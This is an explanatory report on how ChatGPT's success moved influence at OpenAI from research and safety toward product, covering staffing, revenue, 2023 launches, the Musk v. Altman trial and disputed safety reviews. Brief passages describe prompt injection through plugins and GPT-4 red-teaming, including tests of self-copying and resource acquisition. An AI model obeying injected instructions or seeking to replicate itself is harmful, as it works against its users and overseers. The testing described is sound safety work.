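# How ChatGPT's success shifted power from research to product inside OpenAI

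## OpenAI before ChatGPT, and who has described the change

OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It had about 300 employees when it released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on 30 November 2022, and within a year it had grown into a consumer software company. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned less than five days later.

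Many insiders attribute Altman's dismissal to ChatGPT's success. In their account, the money and users it brought in gave more influence to the people who built and sold products and less to researchers and safety staff, and the resulting conflict reached the board. Other insiders say the dispute was about Altman's honesty and that commerce was little more than background. Some of his allies describe a coup by directors with extreme fears about AI. These explanations can overlap, and most of the evidence for each comes from people who took part. To weigh that evidence, a reader needs to know how OpenAI was structured before the launch and what the witnesses stood to gain or lose by talking.

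### A nonprofit in charge of a company

The founders, including Altman, Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, argued that AI could become the most dangerous invention in history and that no large for-profit company should dominate it. Their goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. OpenAI's articles of incorporation legally bound it to benefit humanity.

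OpenAI ran short of money early. Backers pledged $1 billion in 2015, but it had received only $133 million by 2021. Training large models takes expensive compute, the computing power of thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, spent $442 million in total that year, about fourteen times OpenAI's total spending.

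In 2019 OpenAI therefore set up a "capped-profit" company beneath the nonprofit. Investors and employees could hold stakes in it and take profits of up to 100 times the sum invested, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. Someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. A cap that high left plenty of room for ordinary commercial motives. The nonprofit kept control because it owned the entity that managed the business, so its board could hire and fire the chief executive.

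The directors' duty was to the mission, and they were supposed to put the safety of humanity ahead of the company's success and even its survival. Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on certain decisions where the stake created a conflict. By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The three independent directors, who were not employees, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

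Microsoft paid for most of what followed. It invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $2 billion through 2022, together more than twenty times what donors had given by 2021. It received a minority stake without votes, and OpenAI moved its work onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft had no formal say over the mission, but the board governed a company that could not train its next model without Microsoft's money and machines. Employees had shares that gained value as the business grew, an interest that most directors, by design, did not have.

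### The divisions and the people who ran them

The Research division invented and trained the models, and the Applied division turned them into products and sold them. Applied was the younger division, because OpenAI had sold its first product only in 2020, when it began charging outside programmers for access to its language model GPT-3. The product side, meaning Applied and the sales, marketing and support staff, was still small in late 2022.

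Safety work was spread across several groups. The alignment team researched how to make AI systems do what people intend. According to The Atlantic, its work was "further upstream" than everyday moderation and included techniques for getting a model to follow instructions, avoid toxic language and stop presenting falsehoods as fact. A separate and "already small" trust-and-safety staff dealt with people who abused the products. OpenAI and Microsoft also ran a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models and features before release. The groups' concerns ranged from stopping current spammers to controlling a machine more capable than its makers, so people who complained that safety was losing ground might not mean the same thing.

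Five people recur throughout the story:

- **Sam Altman** became chief executive in 2019, after running Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches start-ups. He raised the money and dealt with Microsoft.
- **Greg Brockman**, the president, had been chief technology officer at the payments company Stripe and then at OpenAI. In the early years he and Sutskever ran the laboratory from day to day.
- **Ilya Sutskever** was chief scientist and the best-known researcher in the building. He sat on the board too, which gave the Research division a voice there.
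- **Mira Murati** was chief technology officer. When the board named her interim chief executive in November 2023, it described her as leader of the company's "research, product, and safety functions".
- **Jan Leike** led the alignment team. In July 2023 he and Sutskever took charge of the Superalignment team, set up to work out how to control AI more capable than people.

Research, product and safety all reported to Murati, which complicates any account of OpenAI as two opposing camps. A dispute among the three could reach her well before it reached the board.

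### Quarrels older than the chatbot

The founders were already fighting over money and control in 2017. When they began to discuss a for-profit arm, Musk, then the largest donor, demanded majority control of it. Altman later testified that the demand made him "extremely uncomfortable", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). In an e-mail to both men, Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, warned Musk against a structure in which Musk could become a dictator, and told Altman that his reasons for wanting the top job kept changing. Musk left the board in February 2018.

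Much of what outsiders know about the private side of those years comes from a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in The New Yorker in April 2026. They quote Brockman's 2017 diary, in which he wrote that it would be "a lie" to profess commitment to the nonprofit and then convert within months. He also asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars, but in another entry he wrote that he would be happy not to get rich so long as nobody else did. Farrow and Marantz also report that executives discussed an idea that year to have governments compete to fund OpenAI for fear of being left out. Page Hedley, then the company's ethics adviser, recalled that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Brockman says he never seriously considered auctioning technology to governments.

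Executives dropped that plan after several employees talked about quitting, and Hedley believed that Altman worried more about losing staff than about the danger of the plan itself. The episode is a useful baseline for later changes. OpenAI was then a small laboratory whose only real asset was a few dozen rare specialists, so those specialists could stop executives' plans.

The 2019 deal with Microsoft tested a more formal protection. A year earlier, Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI, had helped draft a charter in which the company promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This was meant to keep laboratories from cutting corners to beat each other. During the Microsoft negotiations, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this clause at the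 top, and Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing in June, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. He confronted Altman, who, by Amodei's account, denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he does not remember this.

"Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei told the reporters. That is too strong a reading of the text, since one laboratory can assist another without merging with it. But a backer with a veto over mergers could have blocked the fullest form of the promise, in which OpenAI merged into the safer project. A commercial partner had therefore gained power over a safety commitment more than three years before ChatGPT.

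The capped-profit conversion also met resistance on the board. Holden Karnofsky, a director and Amodei's brother-in-law, thought the arrangement badly undervalued the nonprofit. Notes made at the time record that he voted against it, while the official minutes record that he abstained. OpenAI stands by the minutes and says that several employees remember him abstaining.

In 2020 Amodei, his sister Daniela and a group of colleagues left to found Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's chief rivals. Many of the people most likely to object to faster commercial releases left with them. Their departure may therefore have weakened the safety side before ChatGPT launched, which counts against any account of a harmonious laboratory that went wrong in 2023. ChatGPT's success could still have changed the balance, but this would be a change of degree. To establish it, one would have to show that after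 the launch researchers usually lost arguments they had sometimes won before.

Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he used to describe his work as "the most fun job in the world until the day we launched ChatGPT", and that the decisions had become very difficult since.

### The reporters and their witnesses

The first detailed account appeared while Altman was still out of office. In *Inside the chaos at OpenAI*, written for The Atlantic, Hao and Warzel (2023) drew on ten interviews with current and former employees. They called the dismissal "the culmination of a power struggle between the company's two ideological extremes", a line Goudarzi (2023) quoted the next day in *A tale of two camps*. They described one camp as technology optimists excited by rapid commercialisation and the other as people who saw AI as a threat to human existence. ChatGPT widened a rift that had already begun to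 form between them.

This source's main strength is that the ten people spoke early, before anyone knew who would win and before lawyers and book contracts had shaped the story. But they were a small share of a staff of several hundred, and ordinary employees knew far more about their own teams than about the boardroom. The article reports, for example, that staff sometimes learned a colleague had been fired only when the name disappeared from Slack, the company's messaging system.

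Current employees also had money at stake that weekend. OpenAI was about to close a tender offer, in which outside investors would buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Thrive Capital, the lead investor, put the deal on hold within hours of the dismissal and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. An employee who told reporters at the time that products were crowding out safety was speaking against their own financial interest, which makes the complaint more believable and employees' praise for Altman less so.

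Karen Hao interviewed about 260 people for her book *Empire of AI*, published in May 2025. More than 90 of them were current or former OpenAI employees, including executives, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, a digest of an article adapted from the book. This is a much broader base than the 2023 article had, and it allows accounts from one team to be checked against those from another. But the book does not independently confirm the article, because Hao's research for the book had already informed it, as the programmer Willison (2023) pointed out at the time in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, a blog note that shares the article's title. Where the book and the article agree, both may be drawing on the same reporter's interviews with the same people.

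*The Optimist*, a biography of Altman by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, also came out in 2025, and its sources include people who knew him long before OpenAI. Hagey reports that senior employees at his first company, Loopt, twice asked its board to remove him, though one Loopt director has denied that those attempts were serious. Her account of the events of 2023 relies on insiders and differs in emphasis from Hao's. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, describes a board that came to distrust Altman and then failed to persuade executives and employees that he had to go. This version is more about trust than about research losing to product. A biographer is likely to find explanations in her subject's character, as a reporter who writes about the industry's power is likely to find them in commerce.

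Farrow and Marantz had the largest collection of documents. They interviewed more than a hundred people with firsthand knowledge of how Altman does business, and spoke to Altman more than a dozen times. They also read the memos about him that Sutskever sent to fellow directors in autumn 2023, and more than 200 pages of notes, e-mails and memos connected with Amodei. They found a long series of alleged deceptions, many of them small, but by their own account neither collection contains a single conclusive piece of evidence.

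Most of those interviews took place more than two years after the events, and by then nearly everyone had taken a side. Amodei ran Anthropic, and Leike had moved there. Sutskever had co-founded the AI company Safe Superintelligence, and Murati had started another, Thinking Machines Lab. Several of the investors who defended Altman had money in OpenAI. Intermediaries connected to Musk had circulated dozens of pages of opposition research on Altman, so a story told by several people may still have a single source. The reporters disclosed that their publisher licenses content to OpenAI and that both of them belong to a class action against Anthropic over the use of their books.

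The documents are less affected by this. An e-mail from spring 2023 shows what its writer thought at the time, before there was a rival company to promote or a dismissal to defend. Sutskever compiled his memos to make a case, so they need more care, but many of the Slack messages in them come from people who did not know they were supplying evidence.

In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit. In their filing, they criticised OpenAI for making departing staff sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements. Anyone bound by such an agreement had another good reason to stay silent or insist on anonymity. The published accounts may therefore under-represent critics who left early, and readers often cannot tell which team an unnamed critic came from.

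### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit put several of the same people under oath. He gave OpenAI roughly $38 million in its early years, in donations and office rent. He founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and sued in a California state court in February 2024, then in federal court on 5 August 2024. He alleged that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, with Microsoft's help, had betrayed the nonprofit mission and enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. The main claims that reached the jury were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026). Musk wanted up to $134 billion in what he called "ill-gotten gains", the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of the restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025. In April 2026 he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity.

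OpenAI answered that Musk had donated without conditions, had wanted a for-profit company himself as long as he controlled it, and was now trying to hinder a competitor. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported that Altman told the jury a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to build safe and powerful AI.

Testimony began in Oakland on 28 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Cross-examination is a harder test than an interview, because a hostile lawyer can confront a witness with old messages and a lie can bring a perjury charge. But the lawyers chose the questions, and Musk's side spent a lot of time on Altman's 2023 dismissal to try to show that he was untrustworthy. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers also ruled that the risk of AI wiping out humanity was outside the scope of the trial. As a result, the testimony contains much about honesty and money but far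 less about whether safety research was losing influence.

Murati is one of the more persuasive witnesses because she criticised both sides. In video testimony, Bloomberg reported, she recalled Musk "creating chaos" among executives and said that Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth. Former directors testified that they had removed Altman over his honesty, his candour and his resistance to oversight. They held no shares in OpenAI, but they had a much-criticised decision to defend. Sutskever said he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal. His doubts therefore began around the month of ChatGPT's release, too early for the commercial growth of 2023 to have caused them.

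The defendants had the most money at stake in the outcome. Brockman's stake in OpenAI appears to be worth about $20 billion, based on a deposition. Altman confirmed in court that he has no direct shares but has an indirect interest through Y Combinator. Musk's lawyers also pressed him on OpenAI's dealings with companies he has invested in, including the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion energy firm Helion.

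On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, stressed that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. The verdict leaves open whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. OpenAI's defence was that any harm to Musk had occurred before a cut-off date, which The American Bazaar gives as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 or 14 November 2021, depending on the claim. All three dates precede ChatGPT's launch, so the verdict has no bearing on what happened inside the company afterwards.

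Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

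## Hiring and product launches in 2023

If ChatGPT's success moved power toward the product side, OpenAI's payroll, income and product launches should show some of the change. These records are patchy because OpenAI was a private company that published few figures. Most of what outsiders know about its growth in 2023 comes from leaks to reporters.

### The argument over headcount

According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, Altman argued for adding no more than about 100 people to a staff of roughly 300, while other executives wanted 500 or more. They compromised on 250 to 300. By the summer, 30 to 50 people were joining each week.

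Altman's preference for fewer hires is evidence against the view that he set out to turn a laboratory into a sales operation. He may have wanted to protect the research culture, or he may have thought that small companies move faster. The executives who wanted more people had practical reasons. Millions of people were using a service that OpenAI's 300 employees had never expected to run at that size, and the company needed staff to keep the servers up, answer customers and deal with abuse. OpenAI would probably have grown a good deal under any chief executive.

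OpenAI had about 770 employees when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, according to press reports. If that is right, it had gained about 470 people in under a year, and at least 61 per cent of its staff had joined after ChatGPT, its first hit product, came out. The true share must be somewhat higher, because some of the original 300 left during the year.

The hiring figure of 30 to 50 people a week must refer to the busiest weeks. At 30 a week, OpenAI would have added more than 700 people between the start of June and mid-November, far more than its total growth for the year. Net growth averaged nine or ten people a week over the whole period. The company still exceeded the top of its compromise range by about 170 people and ended up close to what Altman's colleagues had originally asked for.

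No reliable figure shows how many of the newcomers joined the Research division and how many joined Applied. The best description is from Goldman (2024), who wrote in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* that the hundreds of new employees "often" had backgrounds in product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier staff had come from AI research or safety. "Often" could mean a third of them or most, and Goldman doesn't name any of the product leaders who joined.

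Research was recruiting too. By February 2023 OpenAI had hired more than 50 machine-learning experts from Google, and reportedly dozens of people from Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI weighs raising more funding after losses doubled in 2022* (2023). Their pay contributed to the company's 2022 loss, so many of them must have joined before ChatGPT's release and already been among the original 300. The Research division did not shrink in 2023, but the evidence on backgrounds suggests that it lost influence because the product side grew faster.

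### From $28 million to more than $1 billion a year

OpenAI took in $28 million in 2022 and lost $540 million, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. Most of the revenue came from developers who paid to build on its models. Futurism put that year's costs at about $416 million for computing and data, $89 million for staff and $39 million for everything else. Sales covered about 5 per cent of spending, so the people responsible for them had little claim to set the organisation's priorities.

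OpenAI expected sales of $200 million in 2023. By August it was reportedly earning $80 million a month (Taylor, *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month*, 2023), a pace that would exceed the full-year forecast in a single quarter. Monthly revenue was reported at $133 million by the end of December (The Bend Bulletin, *Despite drama, ChatGPT maker OpenAI is growing revenue at a rapid pace*, 2024). Revenue at the beginning of 2023 is known only indirectly. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI earned $300 million in August 2024, up 1,700 per cent since the start of 2023, which implies a starting figure of about $17 million a month.

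| Period | Revenue per month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, average | $2.3 million | $28 million over the year |
| Start of 2023 | about $17 million | worked back from August 2024 |
| August 2023 | $80 million | monthly figure |
| Mid-October 2023 | about $108 million | annualised rate of $1.3 billion |
| End of December 2023 | $133 million | annualised rate of $1.6 billion |

The $1.6 billion figure is an annualised rate, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, not OpenAI's total revenue for 2023. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an estimate of roughly $850 million for the calendar year. Even in mid-2026, no audited total was available to check this against. When OpenAI filed for a stock market listing that June, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that its finances were still secret.

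The reported figures agree partly because Taylor, SiliconANGLE and the Bend Bulletin all took them from The Information, a technology news site that relied on unnamed people familiar with the numbers. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put annualised revenue for 2023 at $2 billion, a quarter more than the leaked $1.6 billion. She had access to the company's accounts, but she was also promoting the business, used round numbers and did not explain which month she used. By either figure, monthly revenue at the end of 2023 was more than 50 times the 2022 average.

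Revenue on this scale still did not make OpenAI profitable. For 2024 the company expected sales of $3.7 billion, including $2.7 billion from ChatGPT, and a loss of $5 billion. Investors were covering the difference. The 2023 tender offer valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about 66 times its annualised revenue that October. Buyers were paying for expected growth, and each successful launch gave them reason to expect more. The product side was therefore more important to the company than its sales alone would suggest.

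### What each launch required

OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a "research preview", and staff expected little from it. Hao and Warzel report that some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, with the highest guess at 100,000. Brockman announced a million users after five days. OpenAI took computing power from research teams to handle the traffic before it had decided how to make money from the free product. The servers still crashed repeatedly.

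OpenAI introduced a paid subscription, ChatGPT Plus, on 1 February 2023. For $20 a month, subscribers got faster answers and access when the service was too busy for everyone else. This took little new research, because OpenAI was in effect selling priority access to scarce chips. Dylan Patel, chief analyst at the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that spring that ChatGPT cost $700,000 a day to run. That comes to about $255 million a year, more than 60 per cent of what OpenAI spent on computing and data in 2022. Once people were paying, an outage also meant failing to provide what they had paid for, which made it harder for researchers to argue that they should get the same machines.

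In March OpenAI released two more products within two weeks. The first let outside companies build ChatGPT's model into their own services, at a tenth of the price of OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI said its engineers had cut the cost of running the chatbot by 90 per cent since December. GPT-4, a more capable model whose safety review led to a separate dispute, came out on 14 March. Even paying subscribers could send it only a limited number of messages, because OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained".

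Nine days later the company announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services to search for flights or order groceries. OpenAI also supplied its own tools for browsing the web and running code. Researchers had to get a text model to operate these tools reliably. The people who handled abuse had a new kind of problem because the chatbot could now take actions as well as write text. OpenAI's testers had found that plugins without safeguards could help someone send fraudulent e-mail. Plugins could also expose the model to prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or document gives the model instructions its user never intended. OpenAI started with a small group from a waiting list and opened plugins to all subscribers in May.

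The iPhone app arrived on 18 May, and an Android version followed in July. The app ran on existing models, so it needed little from researchers apart from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system, which let people talk to it. It mainly made ChatGPT easier to use more often, which increased traffic on the same chips and gave a small staff more conversations to monitor.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for large companies, on 28 August. It offered GPT-4 without usage limits, at up to twice the speed, and could take in longer documents. These features gave corporate customers priority over other users for computing power. OpenAI also promised not to train its models on these customers' data. Serving them required salespeople, contracts and support staff, which a research laboratory has little need for.

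In September and October, OpenAI added speech, image interpretation, and a new image generator to ChatGPT. On 6 November it held its first developer conference in San Francisco. By then, about 100 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Altman presented GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper model that could handle much longer inputs, and a tool for building custom chatbots without writing code. He also announced a store for these chatbots, which would share revenue with their makers. Researchers and engineers had to have the new model ready by the conference date. The store would require the abuse staff to review the chatbots users built as well as what they typed. Demand after the event exceeded OpenAI's capacity, and Altman paused new subscriptions on 14 November, three days before the board dismissed him.

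Throughout the year, the launches drew on the same limited supply of chips. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, puts the company's total computing capacity for 2023 at 0.2 gigawatts, all from one provider, and believes more capacity would have brought in customers faster. Researchers waiting to run experiments, however, would have seen every new service as competition for the same machines.

### The staff who policed abuse

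The launches put the most visible strain on the trust-and-safety staff. Three people who worked at OpenAI at the time told Hao and Warzel that the new products made an already bad situation worse. The company's traffic-monitoring tool kept failing under the load after ChatGPT's release, and even when it worked, it gave employees little detail about what users were doing. Employees also struggled to build a feature that would automatically ban repeat offenders.

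Much of the traffic now came through products that other companies had built on OpenAI's models, and staff had trouble telling which product it came from. Fraudsters were also creating accounts in bulk to collect the free credit that came with each one, so managers moved staff who handled other kinds of abuse onto fraud. Some employees had mental-health problems under the pressure. Dave Willner, who led trust and safety, left that post in July 2023, saying publicly that the job had become hard to combine with family life after ChatGPT's launch.

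The fraud was costing OpenAI money, but the reassignment also had a safety purpose. Someone who can open unlimited accounts can ignore every ban, so stopping mass sign-ups helped with other abuse as well. Although OpenAI was hiring hundreds of people, managers still had to take staff from one abuse problem to cover another. No reliable count of the trust-and-safety team exists for 2023, so nobody outside the company can say whether the team grew more slowly than the rest of OpenAI or whether abuse grew faster than any team could.

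More staff and better software would have eased these problems. They would not have reassured the alignment team, whose fears were about later models.

### New values on the careers page

In autumn 2023 OpenAI replaced the core values on its careers page. Until at least 25 September, the page listed six, which Semafor recovered from an archived copy: audacious, thoughtful, unpretentious, impact-driven, collaborative and growth-oriented. By 16 October, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT creator quietly changes core values from 'thoughtful' to 'scrappy'*, it listed five different ones: "AGI focus", "intense and scrappy", "scale", "make something people love" and "team spirit".

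Three of the new values would suit almost any fast-growing start-up. "Make something people love" is nearly the same as "Make something people want", the motto of Altman's old firm, Y Combinator. But OpenAI put AGI first and added that anything that did not help with it was "out of scope". Read literally, that would rule out many consumer features, unless one accepts that they pay for AGI. The list fits a company that no longer saw a conflict between its research goal and its products. However, the values were also written for recruitment, so they are better evidence of whom OpenAI wanted to attract than of how people there behaved.

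In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the nonprofit still gave its purpose as building AI that benefits humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In written testimony to the US Senate that May, Altman said the nonprofit's control and the cap on profits kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission. Both statements described the structure correctly, but they didn't address the daily choices about staff and chips that managers have to make in a business growing this fast.

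A story from 2018 gives some idea of the culture that veterans missed. Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, told the jury in *Musk v. Altman* about the staff meeting at which Musk explained why he was leaving. According to The American Bazaar, 50 or 60 people were there. Achiam told Musk that racing to build AGI was unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. Dario Amodei later gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety", according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse. OpenAI's lawyers used the episode to embarrass Musk, but it also shows an employee openly challenging the organisation's largest donor over safety and his colleagues celebrating him for it.

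Veterans who later left tended to describe the shift as a loss. Rosie Campbell, who joined in 2021 and worked on the AGI Readiness team, testified that a "very research-focused" organisation had become more like a product company, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who resigned in May 2024, suggested that OpenAI was dividing the teams that raised concerns, but added that many people there were still working on policy and ethics. Achiam, a veteran who stayed, testified for the company. He holds shares worth more than $10 million according to one account of his testimony and more than $50 million according to another.

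Newcomers' accounts are much harder to find. Reporters seek out people who resign in protest, and a marketing manager who joined in June 2023 and liked the job had no reason to call one. Goldman's account of a clash between two Silicon Valley cultures relies mainly on the contrast in backgrounds and includes no newcomers' own descriptions of the company. Daniel Newman, an industry analyst she interviewed, thought some of OpenAI's troubles were common to any start-up growing so fast. He has a point, because 770 people can't argue in one room as sixty could, and some of what veterans missed would have disappeared at that size even if OpenAI had never sold a subscription.

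### The case for products

OpenAI's leaders deny that selling products took them away from the mission. They argue that the mission needs a business because building AGI costs more than any charity can raise, and that a lab learns how to make AI safe by releasing products to the public. Several of them made the financial argument under oath.

That argument goes back to 2017, when an OpenAI system beat professional players at the video game Dota 2. The system used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error, and the founders concluded that the quickest way to make such systems more capable was to run them on far more computers. Brockman testified that they realised that year that computing power was the resource they most needed. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever told jurors that "to make progress in AI, you need a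 big computer", because the brain is a big computer. If he was right, a laboratory with excellent researchers and few machines would fall behind a richer one, and its ideas about safety would have no influence on the most capable systems.

People on opposing sides of OpenAI's later conflicts agreed that it needed a lot of money. In 2018, Musk wrote to the other founders, "Even raising several hundred million won't be enough." He thought they needed billions a year. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, yet he testified that the founders had never promised to remain a nonprofit. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure". OpenAI's lawyers played recorded depositions from McCauley and Murati to show that the leadership considered huge outside investment necessary. Campbell also conceded that AGI probably required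 significant funding. Although the lawyers chose those clips and Sutskever estimated his own stake at about $7 billion, agreement among people who disagreed about so much else is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI needed the money.

It is less clear whether the money had to be commercial. Altman testified that after Musk stopped his quarterly payments of $5 million, he and Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable donors, which was nowhere near enough, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, answered that Stanford University had raised $3 billion. That is more than five times OpenAI's total costs in 2022, so a very successful charity could, in principle, have funded the laboratory that built ChatGPT. But Stanford has rich alumni and long experience of raising money from them. OpenAI's donors had given a small fraction of that $3 billion, and OpenAI's expected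 loss for 2024 alone was $5 billion.

Molo was asking whether donors could have paid for the research. Altman replied that he could not have got $200 billion into a nonprofit through philanthropy, which addressed how rich the charity had become instead. The $200 billion is roughly what the nonprofit's stake in the company is worth on paper, and a laboratory cannot spend the paper value of its shares on chips.

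OpenAI could attract billions of dollars without a popular consumer product, at least from Microsoft, which wanted to catch up with Google. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that when it first invested, most people at the company doubted that OpenAI's claims would come true. He had seen a robot that could solve a Rubik's cube, but nothing that fitted Microsoft's business. Microsoft invested anyway and, by his account, did not expect a profit. It had put in $3 billion by the end of 2022, out of an eventual $13 billion. That autumn, before ChatGPT's release, the press reported that Microsoft was considering investing more, which led Musk to text Altman that the arrangement was "a bait and switch".

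ChatGPT probably made the later, much larger investments possible. Karan Girotra, a professor at Cornell Tech, told O'Brien that AI had gone from a risky bet to "traditional investment in something we know works". Friar describes a cycle in which better models attract users, users bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more computing and research. In 2023 and 2024 revenue did not cover the costs, so investors' money kept the cycle going. It is more plausible that paying customers persuaded investors to fund research that sales alone could not support. Some of that money then went towards the daily cost of running ChatGPT for those customers.

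The testimony is good evidence that OpenAI needed a business, but much weaker evidence that it had to launch products as fast as it did in 2023. The price of computers in 2017 doesn't show whether the company needed plugins in March or a chatbot store in November. Altman also gave evidence that OpenAI was free to go slower. He testified that under the two companies' agreement, Microsoft could sell only what OpenAI chose to commercialise and would not get any research that OpenAI held back for safety reasons.

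The safety argument for releasing products is that a laboratory cannot foresee everything that millions of people will try. It therefore releases systems while they are still fairly weak, watches how people misuse them, and fixes the faults before releasing a more powerful version. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. Friar similarly recalls that the company released ChatGPT to find out what would happen if people could use advanced AI directly. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board, told the jury that monitoring how people use models after release is one of the company's safeguards. He said that about 200 people worked on safety there, and that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety.

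OpenAI did sometimes learn about faults by releasing products early. In July 2023 it switched off ChatGPT's web browsing after finding that it sometimes displayed the full text of pages whose owners had restricted access. Users had exposed the fault, which did limited harm, and the company withdrew the feature within days. Supporters of early release can reasonably say that it is better to find such a fault in a browsing tool than in a far more capable system.

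But a laboratory can learn from a release only if it monitors how people use it. For much of early 2023, OpenAI's monitoring software was failing, its staff often could not tell which product abuse was coming from, and managers had moved some of the people who studied misuse to work on fraud. So the company was least able to learn from usage while usage was growing fastest. Kolter joined the board in August 2024 and could not speak from experience about that period. His figure of 200 safety staff is for 2026, after OpenAI had had three years to hire them.

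## Three disputes over safety review before release

Watching how people used ChatGPT could reveal problems only after release. To catch them earlier, OpenAI relied on the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), its joint review panel with Microsoft. Between late 2022 and autumn 2023, three incidents led people inside OpenAI to suspect that Altman or Microsoft was bypassing the panel. Because a safety review can delay a launch, attempts to avoid it may be an early sign that a company is putting products ahead of safety.

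### How the panel worked

Most public information about the DSB comes from two statements the companies issued in October 2023, ahead of a British summit on AI safety. OpenAI (2023) described it as a joint board that "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". It ruled only on releases, not on whether to train a model. Microsoft (2023) dated the board's procedures to 2021 and said that a model above the threshold needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably covers building the model into a product such as Microsoft's Bing search engine.

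For each review, staff at both companies wrote up how they had identified, measured and reduced a model's risks. For GPT-4, OpenAI had hired about 50 outside academics and other experts, who spent six months trying to make the model misbehave, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s red team* (2023). One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got it to suggest a new nerve agent. Other testers found that GPT-4 could explain some software vulnerabilities but was poor at exploiting them. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help, and found them ineffective at both. Microsoft also reviewed each finished product later, so the DSB was not the only check on Bing.

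Neither company said who sat on the DSB, how many members it had or how they voted. The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* called the details "opaque". OpenAI's word "approves" implies that a model above the threshold needed the panel's consent before release, but neither company's statement explained who could overrule the panel or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

The panel also had little experience. OpenAI said GPT-4 was the first release that qualified for review, while Microsoft said the companies had used the process for "several frontier models, including GPT-4". Both statements could be true if the other models came after GPT-4. In that case, the panel was handling its first review when the dispute began.

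OpenAI's directors had no role in the process as the companies described it. They depended on Altman to tell them what the panel had decided, unless they asked to see the paperwork.

### GPT-4's unapproved features

In December 2022, three months before GPT-4 came out, Altman assured the directors that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had approved three features planned for the model. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the summary of Keach Hagey's reporting, describes all three as "somewhat controversial". Toner asked for the documentation and found that the safety board had approved only one.

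Farrow and Marantz report that the two most controversial features lacked approval. One let users fine-tune GPT-4, which means training the finished model further on their own examples. Businesses want this to adapt a model to their work, but a customer can also use it to make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The other turned GPT-4 into a personal assistant. An assistant that acts for its user can do more damage with a mistake than a chatbot that only answers questions.

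Toner's papers are not public, so outsiders have to rely on what reporters learned about them. The two published accounts agree, though both may come from the same few directors. They support the claim that Altman's assurance was wrong, but they don't show that the panel had rejected the two features. It may not have finished reviewing them. The accounts also don't show what Altman believed when he spoke. He could have known that the approvals were missing, or mistaken a colleague's optimistic update for a final decision.

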